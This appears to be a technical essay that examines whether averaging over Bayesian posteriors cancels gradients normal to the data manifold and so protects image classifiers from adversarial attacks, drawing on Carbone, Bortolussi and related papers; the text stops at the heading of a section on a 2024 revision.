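In the earlier example of classifiers in the plane, all the data lie on the horizontal axis, so they don't constrain the classifier's vertical slope. If we call that slope $a$, a network computes $f(x) = x_1 + a\,x_2$. Suppose that many networks are trained and each ends up with its own $a$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nearly every network then has a spurious slope that an attacker can use.

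The average of these networks has the same form, and its slope is the mean of their slopes. The mean of $M$ independent draws has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{M}$, so the average of 100 networks has a typical slope of 0.1. For a single network with slope $a = 1$, the decision boundary is 0.71 from the point $(1, 0)$. With a slope of 0.1, the boundary is 0.995 away, almost the full distance of 1 from that point to the other class.

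More normal directions require more networks. With $k$ normal directions and an independent slope in each, the normal part of the gradient averaged over $M$ networks is about $\sqrt{k/M}$ long. If $k$ is 3,000, roughly the codimension of CIFAR-10, a single network's boundary is about 0.018 from the point. Averaging 100 networks increases that distance to 0.18, and bringing it back to 0.71 takes about 3,000.

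The slopes must also have a mean of zero, because averaging does not remove a slope that the networks share.

A Bayesian posterior supplies such slopes in simple cases. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) considers an input coordinate that is zero in every training example. The weights on that coordinate don't affect how well the network fits the data, so the likelihood doesn't depend on them. If the prior treats them as independent of the other weights, their posterior is identical to their prior. Izmailov and colleagues proved a similar result for any direction along which the data are constant. In fully connected networks that they trained on MNIST with HMC, the first-layer weights along directions of very low variance followed the prior almost exactly.

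In the toy example, standard training with a penalty on large weights gives $a = 0$ without averaging. On MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues found that a network trained this way was very robust to random noise along the 50 directions of lowest variance, while the Bayesian average was not. This is compatible with cancellation, because cancellation concerns the slope at the data, not what happens some distance away.

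### Why a perfect fit leaves only normal directions

In the limit of unlimited data and network width that Carbone and colleagues consider, every setting of the weights that the posterior allows fits the data manifold perfectly. Their theorem concludes that, at almost every point $x$ of the manifold,

$$\big\langle \nabla_x L(x, w) \big\rangle_{p(w \mid D)} = 0$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the posterior. An attacker who follows the average gradient then has no direction to follow. To justify the perfect fit, Carbone and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that gradient descent reaches zero loss in this limit.

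The argument starts with a single network. If the loss is zero everywhere on the manifold, it does not change along the manifold, so its gradient has no tangential part. If the manifold filled a whole ball around an input, every direction there would be tangential, so the whole gradient would be zero and a gradient-based attack within the ball would fail. A perfectly fitted network can therefore be vulnerable to such attacks only where the manifold has codimension at least 1.

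Positive codimension is necessary for vulnerability but not sufficient. In the toy example with $a = 0$, the codimension is 1, but the network has no weakness in the vertical direction. The step also requires a perfect fit, but the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on concentric spheres made rare errors on the manifold itself.

The gradient that matters in this step is that of the network's output, not its loss. Squared error has its minimum at zero, so wherever a network fits exactly, the gradient of its squared error is zero in every direction, including the normal ones. In the toy example, the squared error near $(1, 0)$ for a vertical move is $(a\,x_2)^2$, which is flat at $x_2 = 0$ for every $a$. This gradient vanishes without any averaging, yet an attacker can still exploit the output's slope $a$ by starting slightly off the axis.

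*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives a longer version of the argument and states its main theorem for the gradient of the output. The part of this gradient tangent to the manifold need not vanish, because the output has to match the true function along the manifold. In the toy example, this part is the horizontal slope of 1, which all the networks share and averaging therefore doesn't change.

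### A network with the opposite slope

The second step is to show that for every network with normal gradient $v$, another network fits the data equally well and has normal gradient $-v$. The tool for this comes from research on explanations of classifiers. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) wanted to show that a dishonest company could change a classifier's apparent reasons without changing any of its decisions.

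One of their examples is a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The bank then adds a third input, the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Every real applicant satisfies $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax} = 0$, so the bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing it. Adding 1,000 times the expression changes the weights to 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, and anyone who inspects them would think gender hardly matters.

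Subtracting the same amount gives weights of 0.9, −399.9 and 1,000. Each real applicant gets the same score from all three classifiers. But if someone overstates their tax by 0.01, their score falls by 10 under the second classifier and rises by 10 under the third. The average of the second and third is the original classifier, which ignores the tax.

An extension lemma generalises the result to curved manifolds. For any smooth function $f$ on a smooth, closed $d$-dimensional manifold in $\mathbb{R}^n$, and any normal vector $v(x)$ that varies smoothly over the manifold, there is a smooth function $F$ on all of $\mathbb{R}^n$ that equals $f$ on the manifold and has $v(x)$ as the normal part of its gradient there.

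The proof starts with a small patch. Choose coordinates in which $x_1, \dots, x_d$ run along the manifold and $x_{d+1}, \dots, x_n$ are zero on it, and define

$$F(x) = f(x_1, \dots, x_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{n} v_i(x_1, \dots, x_d)\, x_i$$

The sum is zero on the manifold, so $F$ agrees with $f$ there, but its slope in each normal direction $i$ is $v_i$. Anders and colleagues join the patches with smooth weights that add up to 1 at every point. This leaves the slopes unchanged, because overlapping patches have the same value on the manifold and the changes in their weights cancel.

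They also showed that real networks have this freedom. They trained a second image classifier to copy the outputs of a first one, while making the second one's gradients produce an explanation they had chosen. Its outputs closely matched the first classifier's on test images as well as training images. When they removed the estimated normal part of the gradients, the two classifiers' explanations looked similar again, which suggests that most of the difference was off the manifold.

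Carbone and colleagues use a local version of this construction. They add to the network a smooth function that is zero on the manifold and zero outside a small ball around the input under attack. If the function's normal slope at that input is $-2v$, the network's normal slope there changes from $v$ to $-v$. The resulting partner network may differ for each input, so this step does not produce a single network that reverses every slope.

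Bortolussi and colleagues apply the extension lemma directly and allow any normal gradient $v$. They rely on a classical theorem that a wide enough network can approximate a smooth function and its gradient together, to any accuracy, on any bounded region. The theorem requires smooth, bounded activation functions, so it doesn't directly cover the common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for a negative input and returns a positive input unchanged.

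### Equal weight for opposite slopes

The average slope can be nonzero even if every network has an opposite partner. For example, if networks with slope +1 had three quarters of the posterior probability and their opposite partners, with slope −1, had the other quarter, the average slope would be 0.5.

Carbone and colleagues deal with this by assuming an uninformative prior, such as a uniform distribution or a very wide bell curve over the weights. All networks that agree on the data have the same likelihood, so with such a prior they also have the same posterior density. However, the average also depends on how many settings of the weights give each slope, and the lemma doesn't rule out that more settings produce $v$ than $-v$.

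Bortolussi and colleagues state the missing condition, which is that the set of weights producing a given normal gradient must have the same total probability as the set with the same loss and the opposite gradient. They also describe the earlier result as a conjecture that averaging might remove the gradient under certain conditions, although the 2020 paper presented it as a theorem. Their new proof is meant to settle this point.

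### The proof for Gaussian processes

The new proof works directly with functions instead of counting settings of the weights. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which a function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel $K(x, x')$ is the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$, so it determines how strongly an observation at one input affects the prediction at another.

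Suppose the process has mean zero before training, and the training set consists of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with target values $y_1, \dots, y_N$ that contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior mean, which is the average over all functions weighted by how well they fit, is then

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = (\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of training inputs. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ do not depend on $x$. The slope of the mean along a unit normal vector $v$ is therefore

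$$v \cdot \nabla m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \; v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x_i)$$

Now suppose that the data manifold is a linear subspace, meaning a flat surface through the origin. Then $v$ is perpendicular to $x$ and to every training input. If the kernel depends only on the dot product, $K(x,x') = g(x \cdot x')$, each term of the sum contains the factor

$$v \cdot \nabla_x K(x, x_i) = g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

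If the kernel depends on the squared distance, the corresponding factor is $v \cdot (x - x_i)$, which is also zero. Every term is zero, so the mean has exactly zero slope in the normal direction, whatever the coefficients are.

The published theorem also allows kernels that use other powers of the coordinate differences, but the proof works only for squares. With fourth powers, for example, the factor is not zero on the line through the origin and $(1, 2)$.

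Unlike the 2020 argument, this proof holds for any number of training examples, with noisy or even wrong targets, and doesn't require a perfect fit. It also needs no assumption about opposite slopes, because the kernel is symmetric about the subspace. But it does require the manifold to be flat. On a curved manifold, a direction normal to it at $x$ is generally not perpendicular to training examples elsewhere. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation when only nearby examples influence the prediction, because a smooth surface is nearly flat at short range.

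For two-class classification, the posterior mean of the underlying score is also a weighted sum of kernel values, so its slope normal to the data manifold vanishes for the same reason.

The slopes of the individual functions do not vanish. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the variance of these slopes generally stays above zero, just as each toy network keeps its own $a$. The theorem therefore supports averaging over the posterior as a defence, but not drawing a single network for each query.

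### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

A Bayesian network with independent normal priors on its weights converges to a GP as its layers widen, provided that the prior variances shrink in proportion. For a fully connected network, the kernel depends only on $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot x'$ and $x' \cdot x'$. Moving $x$ along $v$ changes the first at the rate $2\,v \cdot x$ and the second at the rate $v \cdot x'$, and does not change the third. Both rates are zero when the data lie in a linear subspace and $v$ is orthogonal to it, so the GP proof also applies to this kernel.

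Bortolussi and colleagues make the same claim for convolutional networks, but there it needs a further condition on the subspace. Convolutional kernels may weight each pixel's contribution differently, and unequal weights can make the sum non-zero even when $v \cdot x' = 0$.

The case for averaging depends on convergence of the posterior, not only the prior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that as a network widens, its exact posterior converges to that of the limiting Gaussian process (GP). They also drew exact samples for small problems and found that at a width of 1,000 the mean and variance were indistinguishable from the GP's.

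However, this is weak convergence, which guarantees only that averages of bounded, continuous quantities converge. The prediction is not bounded, and Hron and colleagues need an extra condition to prove that its average converges. The average gradient needs a similar condition, and Bortolussi and colleagues assume without proof that the gradient is bounded.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) gives a shorter argument that avoids the infinite limit. It covers networks of any width, trained by gradient descent from random starting weights on both the original data and copies transformed by a symmetry, such as a reflection. The paper proves that the ensemble's average prediction respects the symmetry at every stage of training, provided that the architecture is compatible with the symmetry and the symmetry leaves the distribution of starting weights unchanged.

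Reflecting the input space across a linear subspace reverses the normal coordinates and leaves the tangential ones alone. If the training examples lie on the subspace, the reflection doesn't change them. It also doesn't change the distribution of the starting weights if these are independent Gaussians with equal variances. The prediction averaged over networks is therefore the same at a point just above the subspace and at its mirror image just below. If this average is smooth, its slope perpendicular to the subspace is zero at the subspace.

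The same reasoning works for a Bayesian posterior, because the reflection changes neither the prior nor the likelihood. It supplies the equal weights that the 2020 argument lacked, and it covers averaged probabilities and losses as well as averaged scores. It also implies that Bayesian inference isn't necessary for the cancellation on a flat manifold. A large enough ordinary ensemble of fully connected networks, trained from different random starting weights, would have it too.

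### A test on a line

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the cancellation on data from the line $x_1 = x_2$ in the plane, with target values given by $0.2\,x_1^2 - x_1$. This manifold is a linear subspace, so its normal direction is known exactly. They trained networks with one hidden layer using HMC, with three settings of $\sigma$, the amount of noise the model assumes in the targets. They also used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which produces a single network. They then measured the size of the normal slope at 70 points on the line.

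| Training | 16 neurons | 64 neurons | 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, σ = 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| HMC, σ = 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| HMC, σ = 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Ordinary training | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.123 |

With 512 neurons, the average normal slope was 0.123 for ordinary training and 0.013 for HMC at its best setting, a ratio of about nine. At the smallest $\sigma$, the ratio was only 2.6. The tangential slope of the HMC networks stayed between 1.20 and 1.33 at every width, so averaging reduced the normal slope without flattening the function along the line.

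Bortolussi and colleagues interpret the fall in slope with width as the approach to the infinite limit, but the reflection argument suggests a different explanation. Reflection across this line swaps $x_1$ and $x_2$, and if the prior is symmetric in the two inputs, the exact posterior average has zero normal slope at every width, even with 16 neurons. The slopes remaining in the HMC rows would then be sampling error, from too few draws or from a simulation that had not explored the whole posterior. The slope also fell with width under ordinary training, from 0.434 to 0.123, without any averaging.

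The comparison also sets an average of many networks against a single network, so it can't separate the benefit of Bayesian inference from the benefit of averaging. It lacks a control that averages several hundred ordinarily trained networks, which might have done as well as HMC.

Carbone and colleagues ran an earlier test on a curved example, the "half moons" dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane. The average loss gradients of their HMC networks shrank as they increased the number of neurons and training examples. This fits their expectation that some cancellation survives outside the idealised limit. Their experiments on images were a harder test of the same expectation.

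### Which kinds of randomness should work

Carbone and colleagues don't expect every kind of randomness to help. Their main example of a kind that should fail is the bootstrap ensemble, which trains each network on a different random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement.

In the toy example, every such sample still lies on the horizontal axis, so none contains information about $a$. If all the networks start training at $a = 3$, they all finish at $a = 3$, and so does their average. Resampling makes the networks differ along the manifold, where they have data, but not in the normal directions. Carbone and colleagues conclude that the bootstrap is a poor approximation to Bayesian inference when the data occupy a thin surface.

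Proponents of averaging cite an experiment in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018). Bekasov and Murray trained classifiers that were linear in the squared coordinates on 1,000 points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. They then searched for the point where each model gave the wrong class the highest probability. This probability was 0.999 for a single classifier at the posterior's peak, 0.961 for a bootstrap ensemble and 0.558 for an ensemble sampled from the posterior. When they tested the points found for one ensemble on a second ensemble of the same kind, the second bootstrap ensemble gave the wrong class a probability of 0.957, and the second posterior ensemble gave it 0.205.

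The bootstrap clearly failed in this test, but Carbone and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply, because Bekasov and Murray confined their attack to the spheres. Every adversarial point was therefore on the data manifold, and the normal directions played no part. The bootstrap ensemble was overconfident even along the manifold, where resampling should make its members differ. The choice of prior mattered too, since letting all the weights share a non-zero mean, which suits the symmetry of the spheres, lowered the posterior ensemble's error from 0.558 to 0.341.

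Better support comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argue in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the bootstrap's only source of uncertainty is the observed data. If a program has only received rewards of zero, every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero, even in situations the program has never seen.

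Osband and colleagues address this by giving each network its own fixed random function and training the network so that the sum of the two fits the data. The sums then agree where there are data and can differ elsewhere. In the toy example, a fixed random term $a_k x_2$ would survive training because cancelling it would not improve the fit to any example, and the terms would average out across the ensemble. For linear models with normally distributed noise, they prove that a version of this method that also adds noise to the training targets draws exact samples from the posterior. They used the method to improve exploration and did not test it against adversarial attacks.

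The argument against the bootstrap is also weaker for neural networks than for the toy example. The networks in a bootstrap ensemble usually start from different random weights, which produce different normal slopes even if the data are not resampled. By the reflection argument, these slopes should cancel on a flat manifold. A large penalty on the weights would remove the differences but also shrink the slopes.

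Carbone and colleagues expect generic gradient smoothing to fail as well. One form averages a single network's gradient over many noisy copies of an input. If the network is $x_1 + 3x_2$, its slope in the $x_2$ direction is 3 at every copy, so the smoothed slope is also 3. This smoothing can remove small irregularities in a network, but it leaves any consistent slope that the data did not correct.

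The two papers do not define "principled randomisation", but their argument implies that it should leave predictions on the data manifold unchanged and make opposite slopes normal to it equally likely. This is a property of the whole distribution over networks, so adding more randomness of the wrong kind does not bring a defender closer to it. Neither paper tests a non-Bayesian ensemble built to have this property against attacks.

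## What the averaging theorem leaves unprotected

Bortolussi and colleagues proved that, for a flat data manifold through the origin, the averaged prediction has no slope normal to the manifold at points on it. Robust accuracy, however, depends on whether the label stays the same everywhere within the perturbation budget. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that their result guarantees protection only against gradient-based attacks. Even for those attacks, a vanishing average gradient does not by itself make a classifier robust.

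### From a point to the ball around it

Suppose again that all the data lie on the horizontal axis, and that the averaged classifier computes $f(x) = x_1 + 100\,x_2^2$. Its vertical slope is $200\,x_2$, which is zero everywhere on the axis, as the theorem requires. But the score at $(-0.25, 0)$ is −0.25, and moving this point up or down by slightly more than 0.05 makes the score positive. An attacker who stayed on the axis would have to move the point five times as far.

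FGSM misses this weakness. At the data point the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 moves the point only to the right, to −0.19, and the label stays the same. PGD can find the weakness because it starts from a random point. If it starts at $(-0.25, 0.01)$, the vertical slope is already 2, so PGD also moves upwards and ends at $(-0.19, 0.06)$, where the score is 0.17 and the label has changed. FGSM would also succeed if the input were slightly off the manifold, as a photograph with a little camera noise would be.

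The size of the protected region depends on curvature. If the slope in a normal direction is zero at the data point and the second derivative in that direction never exceeds $M$, the label cannot change within a distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,|f(x)|}{M}}$$

In the example, $M$ is 200 and $|f|$ is 0.25, which gives 0.05. The theorem sets no limit on $M$, and averaging may not reduce it. Reflecting a network across the manifold reverses its normal slope but leaves its curvature unchanged. If every network computes $x_1 + a\,x_2 + 100\,x_2^2$ with its own random $a$, the slopes cancel in the average but the whole quadratic term remains.

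This function is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that a trained Bayesian network behaves like it. But in an experiment with data on the line $x_1 = x_2$, Bortolussi and colleagues computed the infinitely wide limit of their network and found that its slope at right angles to the line was zero only on the line itself. Away from the line, the slope depended strongly on the assumed amount of noise in the targets.

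A gradient that is small but not zero may offer no protection. FGSM uses only the sign of each component, so dividing the gradient by a thousand leaves the attack unchanged. Bortolussi and colleagues make this point themselves.

Gradients can also vanish for reasons unrelated to averaging. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) measured how often the gradient was zero to within numerical tolerance, before and after averaging 15 networks. For a small network trained on MNIST with HMC, using the code and settings of Carbone and colleagues, 85.61% of gradients had vanished before averaging and 85.62% afterwards, so cancellation between networks explained almost none of the zeros. With variational inference the share rose from 61% to 82%, so cancellation may explain more of them. On ImageNet, under 0.2% of gradients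 vanished with any of the methods they tested.

### When the assumptions hold

If the data lie in a linear subspace, some kernels protect much more than a single point. When a kernel depends only on the dot product, moving an input at right angles to the subspace does not change its dot product with any training example, so the averaged score stays the same however far the attacker moves the input in that direction.

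The squared-exponential kernel, $K(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, is another example. Its length scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably. Moving an input by $\delta$ along a unit normal vector $v$ adds $\delta^2$ to its squared distance from every training example, so the posterior mean becomes

$$m(x+\delta v) = e^{-\delta^2/2\ell^2}\; m(x)$$

The score falls to 61% of its original value at $\delta = \ell$ and to about 1% at $\delta = 3\ell$, but it never changes sign, so an attacker gains nothing by leaving the subspace. The same is true for several classes that share a kernel, because all the scores shrink by the same factor and the highest stays highest.

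This protection depends on where the designer puts the threshold. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, an input with a score of 1 changes label once $\delta$ exceeds about $1.18\,\ell$. The protection is also weaker when the kernel adds two squared exponentials with different length scales, because the short-range part of the score fades first and the label can flip if the long-range part has the opposite sign.

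The averaging theorem does not protect against attacks along the manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues note that with a finite training set, the average gradient may still have a tangential part, which points towards higher loss along the manifold. If the manifold is approximated by a flat subspace large enough to hold most of the data's variance, attacks within that subspace can succeed with small perturbations. One of the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier was easy to fool even though almost all of its gradient lay inside such a subspace.

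### Surfaces that miss the origin or curve

The flat surface must pass through the origin. Suppose instead that the data lie on the line $x_2 = 1$ and the classes meet at $x_1 = 5$, so that the correct score on the line is $x_1 - 5$. With the linear kernel $K(x,x') = x \cdot x'$, the Gaussian process contains only functions of the form $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with no constant term. Only $x_1 - 5x_2$ matches the correct score on the line, so the posterior concentrates on it given enough accurate data.

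This classifier is much more vulnerable off the manifold than on it. The point $(6, 1)$ is 1 unit from the other class along the line, but raising its second coordinate by slightly more than 0.2 changes its label. Averaging doesn't help, because nearly every function in the posterior has the same normal slope of −5.

Adding a constant term with the same prior variance as the weights would only halve this slope. Subtracting the average input from every example would remove it, since the shifted line passes through the origin. Kernels based on distance avoid the problem because they don't depend on where the origin is.

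This correction doesn't work for curved manifolds. If the data lie on the unit circle and the kernel is linear, the posterior mean is $w \cdot x$. The direction normal to the circle at $x$ is $x$ itself, so the slope in that direction is also $w \cdot x$. It is zero only where the classifier is undecided. With $w = (1, 0)$, the entire gradient at $(1, 0)$ is normal to the circle.

The circle example shows that the average gradient need not vanish on a curved manifold, but it doesn't show that the classifier is weak. The decision boundary runs through the centre of the circle, and an attacker has to move $(1,0)$ by the full radius to reach it. A non-zero normal slope is dangerous only if it is large compared with the score.

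Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds if only nearby training examples influence a prediction. The circle with a squared-exponential kernel gives some idea of how good this approximation is. Suppose training examples cover the unit circle densely, all have a target value of 1, and $\ell$ is much smaller than the radius. The posterior mean then has an outward slope of about −0.5. A single function drawn from the posterior typically has a slope of about $1/\ell$ in that direction. If $\ell$ is 0.1, this slope is about 10, and averaging then removes about 95% of it, so their expectation is reasonable here.

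However, the remaining slope comes from the curvature of the circle, so making the kernel more local does not remove it. The slope also gets steeper as intrinsic dimension increases. On a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius 1, it is about $-d/2$. With $d = 20$ and $\ell = 0.1$, that is roughly as steep as the slopes of the individual functions. Such a slope changes the size of the score and need not reverse its sign, but the average gradient is no longer close to zero.

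The argument from local kernels also applies less well to wide neural networks. In a very wide network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and no biases, the kernel for two orthogonal inputs of equal length is still $1/\pi$, or about 32%, of its value for two identical inputs. Distant training examples therefore contribute to the sum, and their directions may be far from perpendicular to the normal vector at the input.

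### A single draw

The calculation that shows why the average slope vanishes also shows why the slopes of individual networks do not. In a Gaussian process, training examples provide information about a slope only through its covariance with the function's values at those examples. When the data lie on a linear subspace, this covariance is zero for slopes in directions normal to it. Any amount of training therefore leaves the mean of a normal slope at zero and its variance the same as under the prior.

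For a squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance of 1, the slope in each normal direction has a standard deviation of $1/\ell$. With 3,000 normal directions, the normal part of a single function's gradient is about $55/\ell$ long. Carbone and colleagues saw the same contrast in their image experiments, where single sampled networks had gradients far from zero.

A defender who samples one network is therefore using a vulnerable one, but to exploit this, the attacker has to know which network was drawn. In the earlier example of random slopes in 3,000 normal directions, an attacker who sees the draw needs a perturbation of only about 0.018. An attacker who must choose the perturbation before the draw, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, succeeds at most about 4% of the time. With the same budget, an attacker never succeeds against the average. In this idealised case secrecy provides most of the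 protection, and a defender who reuses one draw for many queries may lose that protection.

### Weaknesses that the networks share

In the idealised case, the slopes are independent and centred on zero, so no perturbation works against most of the networks. But real data vary slightly in many directions that are normal to the strictly defined manifold, and this variation can give every network the same slope.

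Bayesian linear regression makes this easy to calculate. If an input coordinate is uncorrelated with the others, has variance $v$ and has covariance $c$ with the label, its average weight under the posterior is

$$\frac{c}{v + \sigma^2/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and the prior variance of the weight is 1. Take a faint coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of only 0.1 with a label of variance 1. With 50,000 examples and $\sigma = 1$, its average weight is about 8.3, while individual draws typically differ from this by only 0.4. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 would get a weight of only 0.5. The faint coordinate is a fragile feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and averaging over the posterior preserves it almost perfectly.

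More generally, suppose the gradient of each network is the sum of a shared part of length $s$ and an independent part of typical length $u$ with mean zero. The average over $k$ networks then has a length of about

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{u^2}{k}}$$

The second term vanishes as $k$ grows, but the first does not. The cosine similarity of two networks' gradients, which is about $s^2/(s^2+u^2)$, therefore determines how much averaging can achieve.

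*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that, for a standard attack, the average cosine similarity was 0.185 among the models the attack used, 0.061 among models it had not used, and 0.024 between the two groups. The table shows how long the averaged gradient would be at each of these values, relative to the gradient of a single network.

| Cosine similarity | 10 networks | 100 networks | Unlimited networks |
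|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.024 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.061 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.185 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

At a similarity of 0.061, even unlimited averaging makes the gradient only four times shorter. After about 15 networks, the shared part of the gradient is longer than what remains of the independent parts. Networks with the same architecture and training data, such as draws from one posterior, probably have more similar gradients than these models do.

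Averaging also helps attackers find the adversarial directions that networks share, because it removes those that work on only one network. Gubri and colleagues made adversarial examples using groups of separately trained ImageNet networks and tested them on another network with the same architecture. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, the success rate was 65% with one network, 80% with two, 95% with five and 98.5% with 15. Drawing the networks approximately from a Bayesian posterior instead gave a success rate of 94% and took much less training than 15 separate networks.

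They argue that the best perturbation for fooling an unknown network is the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, averaged over the posterior. An attacker targeting the Bayesian average itself would want the same perturbation. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach further and improved the average attack success rate on ImageNet by about 19 percentage points over other recent methods. A perturbation that fools nearly every network will usually fool their average too, although the average can still be right if the networks' errors are spread over different wrong labels.

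Attacks transfer less well between different architectures, but the transfer rate depends heavily on the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples on one convolutional network with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A basic iterative version of FGSM fooled that network 99.6% of the time, an older convolutional network 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer 7.5% of the time. GRA, an attack designed to transfer, fooled the older network 84.6% of the time and the transformer 46.3% of the time. Low transfer from a basic attack is therefore poor evidence that two networks share few weaknesses.

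Models can also share weaknesses further from the original input that their gradients there don't reveal. *FlyHack* (2026) compares small vision models, including convolutional networks of the same size that differ only in their random seeds. The average cosine similarity between these networks' gradients was −0.08, so by the formula they should cancel almost completely. Yet half of the 24 fixed-size attacks tried transferred between the networks, though a sample this small is only suggestive.

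Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked groups of up to 64 image classifiers with different architectures and training data, trying to make classifiers outside the group output a chosen wrong label. As they added networks, the simple average of the gradients shrank towards zero, and an attack that followed it stalled. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary networks point in largely random directions, which would make them cancel when averaged. The case for averaging relies on this cancellation.

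But the networks still had adversarial examples in common. Liu and colleagues switched to an attack that searches for perturbations on which the networks' gradients agree, and its success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of networks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it made three unseen classifiers label images as cars 58% to 79% of the time. With more networks, the perturbations also looked more like the target object, which suggests that the networks share some real features of the class.

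These classifiers were not draws from a posterior, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem directly. But they differed from one another more than posterior draws normally would, which makes it harder to argue that posterior draws would share no adversarial examples.

### The same average without randomness

For regression, a deterministic method gives exactly the same predictions as the Gaussian process average. Kernel ridge regression chooses the function $f$ that minimises

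$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_K^2$$

where the norm $\|f\|_K$ measures how complicated $f$ is relative to the kernel $K$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for complexity. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), a monograph on the two methods, sets out the equivalence. If the prior mean is zero and $\lambda = \sigma^2/n$, the minimiser is the posterior mean. The two classifiers then have the same gradients and the same adversarial examples.

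In the example with data on the horizontal axis, ridge regression gives a vertical slope of zero. Posterior averaging gives the same result because positive and negative slopes cancel. The protection comes from removing slopes that the data do not support, and random sampling is only one way to do that. It is less exact than ridge regression because a finite number of draws leaves some slope behind.

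The equivalence makes ordinary regularised classifiers relevant to the Bayesian average. The support vector machines of Tanay and Griffin use a similar penalty with a different loss, and they gave heavy weight to low-variance directions when the penalty was weak. In ridge regression the matching penalty, $\sigma^2/n$, weakens as the training set grows. With 50,000 examples and $\sigma = 1$ it is 0.00002, too small to suppress the faint coordinate above, whose variance is 0.0001.

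For classification, ridge regression does not generally reproduce the posterior mean of the score. A finite-width network may have no single setting of its weights that reproduces the average. A defender could train another network to copy the average, but the copy would also have to match it off the manifold, where the protection matters.

A posterior also provides a variance, which ridge regression does not. With the squared-exponential kernel, a prior variance of 1 and perfect knowledge of the function on a linear subspace, the variance at a distance $\delta$ from the subspace is $1 - e^{-\delta^2/\ell^2}$. It rises from 0 on the subspace to 0.63 at $\delta = \ell$, so a defender could reject inputs with a high variance. This defence doesn't require randomness either. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* includes a proof that, for noise-free targets, the posterior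 standard deviation equals the largest error the prediction could have for any function with $\|f\|_K \le 1$.

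## How Bayesian networks fare under attack

Networks trained on images don't meet the averaging theorem's conditions exactly, so only experiments can show whether posterior averaging protects them. Carbone and colleagues reported in 2020 that it does, but in 2024 Feng and colleagues corrected faults in that study's attack code and found almost no robustness.

### The original evidence

Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing with HMC and VI. As they averaged over more draws from the posterior, the gradient of the loss shrank, and with 100 draws most of its components were close to zero. They attacked 500 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range, using gradients averaged over 250 draws. As a control, they moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table shows the share of images the networks still labelled correctly.

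| Data and training | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

They concluded that vanishing gradients had made FGSM and PGD ineffective. That is probably right, but an ineffective attack is poor evidence that a classifier is robust. The random perturbations are within the budget, so an attacker could use them too. The robust accuracy of the HMC network on MNIST is therefore at most about 85%, even though its accuracy under PGD was 97%.

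Random sign perturbations are normally a weak attack in high dimensions, so if they do more damage than PGD, the gradients PGD uses are probably uninformative. FGSM also did more damage than PGD in three of the four rows. Athalye and colleagues list both results among the warning signs of a flawed attack.

### The 2024 revision

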